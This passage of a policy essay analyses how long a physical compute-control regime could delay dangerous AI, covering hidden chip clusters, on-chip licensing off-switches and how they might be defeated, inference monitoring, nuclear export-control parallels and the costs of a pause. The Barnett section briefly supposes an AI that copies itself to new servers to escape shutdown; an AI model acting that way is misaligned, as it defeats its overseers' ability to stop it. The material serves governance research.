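A regime has to register smaller clusters to reduce what hidden hardware can do. Scher and colleagues point out that if compute needs fall 3x a year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring must fall at the same rate. A limit that starts at sixteen H100s would reach a single H100 after two and a half years and a single RTX 5090 gaming card after about four. If compute needs fall 10x a year, it would reach the H100 in 14 months and the gaming card in just under two years.

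The draft mentions lowering the limit to eight H100s, the number in one standard server, as a possible next step. That would halve what an unregistered cluster can do, which would extend the regime by 3.6 months if compute needs fall tenfold a year. Scher and colleagues chose sixteen partly because the lower the limit, the harder it is to enforce.

Koopmanschap and Barten try to work out where enforcement would break down by dividing it into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. The first two depend relatively little on cluster size, because inspectors can watch each known chip and only a few factories make new ones. Finding hidden chips fails first, because the signs of a data centre disappear as clusters shrink.

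| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | One of several hundred to 1,300 large data centres, or a factory |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | One of millions of medium-sized commercial buildings |

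The smallest of these sites fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, as long as nobody is hiding them. Their main evidence is a program that spotted every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed all four below that size. Because there were only four, the boundary is rough. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than a program built from public data. But an owner can make a site much harder to find by trying to hide it, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

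They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which would grow as the limit fell. One of the four sites the program missed was a small university cluster. With a limit of 100 H100-equivalents, inspectors would check the electricity use of ordinary businesses, and with a limit of one, they would register individual workstations.

Most advocates of compute controls don't want to go further than that. Sastry and colleagues propose limiting the controls to specialised AI chips, though they expect better hardware and software to make them less effective over time. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and call it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. For them, the regime would end when gaming computers became powerful enough to be dangerous, even if a government could keep it going.

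There are less intrusive ways to limit small clusters. Barnett suggests restricting direct sales to small buyers and offering them remote access to large data centres instead. They could still use the chips, but they would have to trust a cloud company with their work. To stop people from combining small clusters over the internet, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of each cluster, as the draft treaty does. Internet providers could also look for the unusual traffic produced by training across several clusters. Both measures would work more reliably against careless owners than determined ones, and a skilled operator might disguise the traffic.

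### Safeguards built into new chips

New chips could enforce some of the rules themselves. A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The check fails if someone copies the key and answers from another machine. Barnett wants such checks to be permanent, so that a chip stops working unless it keeps passing them.

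An off-switch would give the authorities more control. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into every AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as routing data. The blocks work as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, each block has an allowance of zero and refuses to do its part.
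2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the body that authorises use.
3. That body signs a licence for the number with its private key. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then increases its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops again.

The authorities can switch a chip off by no longer issuing licences for it. They don't have to send it a command, so this works even if the chip is in a shielded room with no internet connection. In the main design, the chip contains no secret worth stealing, and anyone who wants to unlock it must defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100's area. The design aims to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000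 chips, and Petrie treats resistance to a state as a more ambitious goal.

This licensing scheme would survive many kinds of break-in, but the authorising body's private keys would become a very attractive target. A thief could use them to license any chip, and destroying every copy would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. Licences could last for days so that a network failure would not stop the chips at once, and couriers could carry new licences on storage devices in an emergency. A breach-resistant regime might normally deliver licences by courier and keep the keys off networks entirely.

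The delay in deploying on-chip controls is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough of the world's chips, or five and a half to eight years in total. With 1,000 hidden H100s, the regime in the illustration lasts four years if efficiency improves 3x a year, and less than two if it improves 10x. On-chip controls would therefore arrive too late unless something else had already slowed the efficiency gains.

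Scher and colleagues think that once the technology exists, governments could add some safeguards to older chips in one to two years if they were already tracking those chips. This doesn't help with chips they haven't found, and Petrie's blocks have to be part of a chip from the start.

Rules for known data centres look more achievable. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could not verify such rules today, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Their plan would install special verification hardware in each data centre and use a shared facility, checked by both sides, to examine sensitive work without revealing it. They deliberately assume that developers will learn to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so their plan has to cover small data centres too. They are much less hopeful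 about detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons.

On-chip controls would affect every lawful buyer of the new chips. A hospital or weather service would need regular permission to use its own computers, and would have to trust that no government would withhold that permission for reasons unrelated to the controls' purpose. Foreign buyers might find this hard to accept, particularly if another country decided who got permission.

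### Monitoring inference

If someone has already trained a dangerous model, the regime has to control who runs it. Barnett thinks this is much harder than restricting training. Inspectors would have to detect forbidden work, such as weapons design or AI research, or confirm that chips were running only approved models. They would also have to monitor every cluster big enough to run the model. At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights fits in one eight-chip server, so even the draft treaty's sixteen-chip limit would be too high.

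Distinguishing inference from training is easier. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so Scher and colleagues suggest restricting a data centre to slow network cables. The data centre could then run existing models but not train large new ones. Inspectors could also use software to recognise training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy when data centre operators cooperated, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

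Neither method reveals whether a model is helping to develop a medicine or a weapon. Finding out requires looking at what people ask the model and what it answers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor or control inference and finds that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. These tools work reasonably well when the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't very skilled. Ansari rates none of them adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove any safeguard built into the model. The ratings don't cover models that people run on their own computers, where a stolen model would probably end up.

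Monitoring inference is much more intrusive than monitoring training. Few organisations train large models, and an inspector can look at their plans in advance. More than a billion people use AI, and their questions cover medical problems, legal disputes and company secrets. Ansari notes that checking individual queries raises more serious privacy problems than checking training runs, and that the law has not caught up with the technology.

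Regulators could instead limit the amount of inference, but Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that this would be awkward because the limit would depend on how someone used a model as well as on the model itself. Extra inference also stops helping at some point. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might not make good use of most of it, so counting the operations would exaggerate the danger. Ord suggests that adding a second, lower threshold might make the approach work, but he still considers inference a big challenge for compute thresholds.

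Newer methods make better use of inference, even in small models. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let a Qwen model with 4 billion weights match larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini. A model that small can run on a good laptop. If such techniques made small models dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor personal computers, a step most supporters of compute controls reject.

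Cutting the power is the last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work reliably at monitored sites, because an inspector can disconnect every chip from a single point. But it would stop the ordinary services those chips provide, and chips outside the regime would keep running.

### Losses that governments could not reverse

Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines 15 developments that could make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI, and assesses how easily governments could reverse each one.

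| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new approaches to AI and greater use of inference; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training across many small clusters; failed research restrictions; dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
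| Reversible | Ways around chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

All five developments in the first row involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. In the hold-time formula, they increase g or reduce the hold time to zero. Untracked chips increase U, which usually matters less, and a government that finds them can still seize them. But Barnett thinks chips could spread so widely that the damage would be effectively permanent.

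Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, help to build another that could, or become such a model after modification. A model trained to automate a company's own research might therefore qualify. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train one, and the danger is less obvious than with a model that can design a weapon.

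A more speculative case is an AI that survives without human help, obtaining its own computing power and copying itself to new servers when people try to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even those might fail, since some data centres have shielding against such pulses.

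Barnett finds no visible point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict before training what a model will be able to do, or how to measure whether it could drive dangerous AI research by itself, so governments might discover the limit only after passing it. Barnett therefore wants them to start early with measures that cost relatively little, such as tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and requiring companies to report what their models can do. Inspectors could even work permanently at AI companies, as they do at American nuclear power plants.

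Uncertainty about the point of no return is a reasonable argument for starting early, but it also means nobody can show that the point is still ahead, so it is hard to know how much an early start would achieve. The hold-time formula has the same weakness because it needs a value for C0, which no one can measure in advance.

### Do compute thresholds track danger at all?

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing rapidly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict what a model will do at a given scale. Hooker calls existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". When the paper appeared, no deployed model had reached the threshold in the American executive order, so Hooker saw the rule as based on predictions of future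 dangers rather than on harms from models already in use.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett worries that governments will lose the ability to enforce a compute threshold. If Hooker is right that the threshold doesn't separate dangerous models from safe ones, that ability is worth less, and enforcement burdens the wrong people. The objection is strongest for specialised models and for models that gain much of their ability from inference. It is weaker for the most capable general models, which have taken enormous amounts of compute to train.

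Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute, which speeds up the efficiency gains that undermine the thresholds. This effect is probably small for the reporting rules now in force, because chips are already expensive enough to make efficiency worthwhile. A ban would create a much stronger incentive, since the only lawful way to build a better model would be to get more out of the permitted compute. The draft treaty's research restrictions would have to overcome that incentive before they could reduce g at all.

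Defenders of thresholds concede much of Hooker's case. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats them as one tool among many and calls for more research on when to update them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate AI systems well. It adds that asking a developer to register a large model does little harm even if the model turns out to be safe. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker led, also recommends thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

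Changing a threshold can be fairly quick. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can update the EU's figure without a full vote in Parliament. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, even though better methods are making models below the current one more capable. Regulators have reason to raise the number if they want to avoid burdening ordinary developers, but to lower it if they want to keep catching the same capabilities.

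The defence also works better for reporting rules than for a ban. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and says it should not directly determine high-stakes decisions, which would include forbidding a training run. Scher and colleagues reply that they would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, while inspectors can check compute in advance.

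That is a good reason to use compute for a ban meant to prevent a model from ever existing. It is also why revising the threshold can't fully answer Hooker's objection. The panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would lower the limit after a model had reached a given ability with less compute than before. If that ability was the dangerous one, the weights would already exist.

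## Is the delay worth having?

If compute needs keep falling tenfold a year, a regime that starts before anyone has trained a dangerous model might hold for one to four years, depending on how many chips stay hidden. Some researchers think even a short delay is valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare. Others expect no defence to work against the most capable systems, so they think a delay has to last until developers know how to control them.

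### Leaders meet a danger first

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that correctly classified 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. By 2021 it cost $5. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown cite these prices in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The drop in price allowed people with very little money to train such a program (the access effect) and anyone with $1,000 to train a better one (the performance effect).

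The biggest spenders therefore usually reach a dangerous capability before anyone else. Suppose it takes 10^27 FLOP to train, and compute needs fall tenfold a year. A company that can afford 10^27 FLOP gets it at once, while a rival with 10^25 has to wait two years. By then, the leader's 10^27 FLOP goes as far as 10^29 would have at the start. A developer with R times as much compute as a follower has a head start of

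t = ln R / ln g

years, where g is again the yearly fall in compute needs. At 3x a year, the rival would wait just over four years.

The leader can use the head start to test the model, warn the government and build defences. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call this interval a critical period. For example, security tools based on the best model might find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Heim and Pilz think it may sometimes make sense for governments to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible groups' access to compute.

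The calculation assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that developers use only models they trained themselves. The last is the least realistic. Open-weight models follow the leaders within three to ten months, so the head start is much shorter than two years. The leader may also fail to notice the danger. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect some dangerous abilities to become apparent only once a model is widely available. They add that companies may have little reason to build defences for everyone else, so governments might have to pay for them.

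A ban on large training runs would take away part of the leaders' advantage. No lawful developer could train a stronger frontier model, but people with hidden chips would still benefit from the access effect. Defenders would benefit from having far more chips, but their models would be no better than when the ban began. Anyone who relies on stronger models for defence needs the frontier to keep advancing, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prevent.

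### Is it enough to govern the frontier?

*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is the last of three reports on AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has computed or block forbidden uses. In reply to the objection that better algorithms undermine compute limits, Aarne and Petrie argue that a moving frontier makes regulation easier. They say better algorithms usually improve the largest models too, so whoever has the most compute should stay ahead and could use that lead to protect others from older capabilities. An international scheme would then need to govern only the "ever-moving frontier".

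If they are right, regulators could raise their thresholds as the frontier advanced. That would avoid one of the worst problems with a hardware regime, which is having to lower the thresholds until they cover university departments and home computers. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming cards altogether.

The argument depends on defences arriving before dangerous models spread, which Aarne and Petrie assert more than they demonstrate. They also expect that someone with only a few chips would rarely get a powerful model's weights, as long as the special chips protected legitimate developers. Companies that release their weights have already weakened that assumption. The report also lists taking a model out of the protected system as a possible attack, which might require tampering with only one device.

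Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power could turn out to be a serious threat. In that case they would rely on police and intelligence agencies using AI to stop attackers, because recalling the gaming cards already in people's homes would probably be impractical by then.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Chip controls can limit how many companies build the largest clusters, but they can't keep a fixed capability scarce for long, because it gets cheaper every year.

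Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The inspections become more invasive and less effective.

Toner therefore wants governments to stop aiming for permanent control and to use what she calls an adaptation buffer. This is the period between when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when that capability is widely available. Governments can lengthen it by delaying the capability's spread or by forecasting the danger earlier. Earlier forecasts don't require control over hardware, and they still help if someone later steals the model.

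Toner's argument is less opposed to a physical regime than the essay's title suggests. Toner supports limited efforts to delay a capability's spread and thinks that many advocates of non-proliferation want only a year or two of delay. A regime that held for two years would provide a much longer buffer than the present gap between closed and open-weight models. Toner's objection applies to a government that treats the regime as a permanent solution and neglects everything else.

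The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that export controls and similar measures gain a few months at most, so the priority should be resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. They base this estimate on how quickly followers catch up today, when nothing stops them from training large models. A ban that applied to everyone might bring a longer delay, but its drawbacks would be much greater.

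### When defence can't keep up

Attackers have a lasting advantage in some fields. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of protein structure prediction, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They accept that governments may have to limit who can develop a capability if attack is much easier than defence, if defence would be too invasive, or if nobody can control the model. They mention moratoria on specific areas of research as one option.

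Scher and colleagues think such exceptions make adaptation an inadequate strategy. Biological weapons may be too hard to defend against. In computer security, defenders might eventually win, but attackers could have capable models before anyone has secured all the important systems. They also expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to produce entirely new kinds of technology. They consider it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one would be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. They therefore think governments should act before anyone trains the first dangerous model.

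The claims about biology and computer security are plausible, and others make them too. The claim about unknown technologies is much more speculative, because nobody can examine the balance between attack and defence for a weapon that doesn't exist. But adaptation normally depends on learning from attacks that most people survive, so it would fail if the first attack were bad enough.

Loss of control is a different problem from misuse, because a leader that trains an uncontrollable model creates the danger itself and can hardly rely on that model for defence. Pilz, Heim and Brown add that even if the leader recognises the problem and keeps the model switched off, someone else will eventually be able to build one as training gets cheaper. Toner explicitly excludes loss of control from the case for adaptation buffers. Much of Toner's apparent disagreement with Scher and colleagues therefore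 arises because they are concerned with different dangers.

### What the time is for

In biology, much of the useful work is outside AI. Toner, who stresses that she is not an expert in the field, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring outbreaks and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments can act now on the practical steps between knowing how to make a weapon and having one.

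DNA suppliers and laboratory equipment are also physical chokepoints, and better AI training methods don't remove them. A capable model might help an attacker get around the screening, but the attacker would still have to obtain physical materials or equipment. To prepare for an attack, a government could buy masks within months, while a broad-spectrum vaccine would probably take years to develop and might not work.

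In computer security, defenders need time to find flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed. Toner wants governments to help the companies that run critical infrastructure prepare, and wants developers to build the abilities of the best models into widely used security software before attackers have similar models. The history of fuzzers, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe, is somewhat encouraging. These programs search for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. For years they have been far better than people at finding some flaws. Anyone can download them, but they became standard tools for defenders, who also had better access to the systems they were testing.

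Schools, hospitals and small government agencies may benefit much less from a short delay. They often lack the staff to test their systems or install fixes, and an extra six months won't change that unless someone pays for help.

Preventing loss of control may take the longest. Developers need to learn how to make powerful AI reliably pursue the goals they intend, and how to check that they have succeeded. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The group has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

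Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Before lifting the restrictions, they would want an alignment field with years of successful work behind it and a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. AI could do some of this research, which might shorten the wait. They don't want to count on that, because early systems may be unable to solve the hardest problems and more capable ones may not be trustworthy.

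The physical regime in the earlier illustration would therefore probably last long enough for some improvements in biology and computer security. It would last long enough for alignment only if Amodei's estimate is roughly right or the efficiency gains slow sharply.

### Do people use the time they get?

The evidence is mostly discouraging. More than two years after RAND's warning, the leading AI companies are still only about halfway up its security scale.

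Toner judged that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known biological weapons had already begun by early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help. Toner suggested measures including rules for screening DNA orders, like those in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that people with very different views of AI support, such as audits and protection for safety researchers.

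They explain this partly by how American government works. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to change what they do. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily, and the companies bear most of the immediate cost.

People have also adapted to internet security threats, but often too late. Programmers improved browsers, operating systems and repair procedures after computer worms had caused billions of dollars in damage. That is a reasonable way to deal with attacks that society can absorb, but a bad precedent for dealing with a pandemic.

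A treaty might lead governments to use the time better than they have so far. Leaders worried enough to ban large training runs would probably also be willing to pay for vaccines, security repairs and alignment research. But a successful ban could make the danger seem less urgent, and politicians might then cut this funding.

### What nuclear export controls delayed

Nuclear weapons are the best-known test of whether controlling physical inputs can slow a dangerous technology. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that every dedicated weapons project launched before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten launched after that, only three succeeded, taking an average of about seventeen years.

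Export controls developed over the same period, but it is hard to say how much of the slowdown they caused. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) uses newly released archives to examine the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting countries coordinate their controls. Stewart argues that the group was incomplete when governments created it in the 1970s and became functional only in the 1990s. Projects launched in the 1970s and 1980s therefore began before the system worked properly.

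Poor management is another explanation. Hymans writes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that building a bomb has become technically easier, but managing such a project remains extremely difficult. Later projects could have failed for that reason even if suppliers had sold them more equipment.

Kemp (2014) goes further in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, a study of the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas to separate out the form needed for a bomb. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies, and concluded that nearly every state could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. A secret centrifuge programme is also extremely hard to detect.

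In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Kemp said that the technological barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. But he thought controls could still make things worse for states that ran research badly, such as Libya and possibly Iraq. This fits Hymans's explanation fairly well. Export controls probably delayed weak organisations most and did little to stop competent ones.

None of these findings establishes how many years the controls added. The ten-year difference between Hymans's averages can't be used as an estimate, because it depends on only three later successes and combines the effects of controls, management, diplomacy and military force. The record does suggest that leaky controls can contribute to a long delay when the project itself is difficult.

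Training a frontier model is similarly difficult because it takes a large, well-run organisation as well as chips, but using a copied model doesn't require such an organisation. A country that steals a centrifuge design still has to build the machines and run them for years, while a thief who copies a model has the finished product. Bad management might stop a government from training a leading model, but it would be unlikely to stop a small team from running one on sixteen chips.

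The barrier also falls much faster for AI. Manufacturing technology took decades to make centrifuges easier to build, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it falls a hundredfold in two years.

Kemp would like governments to pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons. Most countries that could build them have chosen not to, partly because they value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation. Similar pressure might persuade a government not to train a dangerous model, but it is unlikely to stop a criminal who has already downloaded one from using it.

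### How much time does a pause buy?

One recent example of a delay is Anthropic's decision to put off pre-training its next model until at least January, which Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November 2026 in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The delay is at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, explains that the company mainly wants time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment.

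Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Pre-training is only one step in AI development, and Anthropic's research and its competitors' work continue during the delay. When Anthropic starts the delayed run, it can also use any methods its researchers have since improved.

The same model gives longer delays for waiting periods, during which a company can't use a new AI model to help develop the next one. Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on superintelligence using the AI Futures Project's model.

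| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
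| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect because the delays accumulate, but the effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All the figures come from one model of AI progress, so Lifland's agreement with Gould and Bostock is not independent confirmation. Lifland also makes what he describes as a generous assumption, that companies would keep to the longer wait for every small improvement.

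Anthropic could still use its six weeks well. The estimate measures how much later a danger arrives, not how much better prepared the company will be. If Anthropic prevents a theft of its weights by improving their security, the benefit could last for years.

A physical regime would delay more than one company and more than one input to AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are estimates of how soon someone else would reach the current frontier, which may still be well short of superintelligence.

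The first estimate may be too low. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil or steal, and worse algorithms to steal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a joint agreement. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing the race.

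### What a delay costs

A regime that tracks chips and researchers gives governments considerable power. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that officials who started with chips would go on to license models, restrict open weights and decide which research people could publish. They ask supporters of such measures to say where they would stop. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It eventually dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

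Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, but they think the present course is more dangerous because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close and its builders can control it. If superintelligence is decades away, the treaty would create the surveillance powers long before they were needed.

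Countries without much AI hardware would have their own complaints. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, describe a long-running dispute over how to balance export controls against the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology. AI has many more civilian uses than uranium enrichment, so a similar dispute over chips could be worse.

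The benefits lost to delay could be very large. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the more general point that limiting what developers build, and how it spreads, blocks useful applications as well as harmful ones. The draft treaty would reduce this loss by allowing existing models and specialised medical AI, but patients would still miss out on whatever a stronger general model could have discovered.

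Whether a halt is worthwhile depends heavily on the danger it averts, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If stronger AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a five-year halt would lead to 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the halt would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, which would save 82 million lives on average. If stronger AI could prevent half of all deaths, the halt would lead to 150 million preventable deaths and would have to lower the chance of extinction by almost two points to be worthwhile. In either case, a halt that only prevented an attack that would have killed a million people would lose far more lives than it saved.

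The calculation leaves out future generations and everything except deaths, and nobody knows any of the inputs well. But it explains why people who expect extinction accept drawbacks that people who worry mainly about misuse reject.

The end of a regime could also be dangerous, because developers could make years of progress in a single training run if the controls suddenly collapsed. If efficiency improved by only 1.3x a year under a research ban, each chip would be about 14 times as useful for training after ten years. At 3x a year, it would be about 59,000 times as useful. Factories could have made many more chips in the meantime.

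Many developers might also restart at the same time, so none would have much of a head start to find the dangers and prepare defences. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments rely on non-proliferation and neglect resilience, the damage will be greater when the controls fail.

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that lets countries keep their AI chips, so a country that broke it could build a forbidden model fairly quickly. They also considered having governments dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, in which case rebuilding might take a decade or more. But people would lose the use of existing AI too, so the draft relies on monitoring instead.

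Governments could make the jump smaller by raising the limits in stages and testing the models at each stage. Scher and colleagues suggest a cautious, globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. Either plan would work only if the regime could still stop anyone from moving faster.
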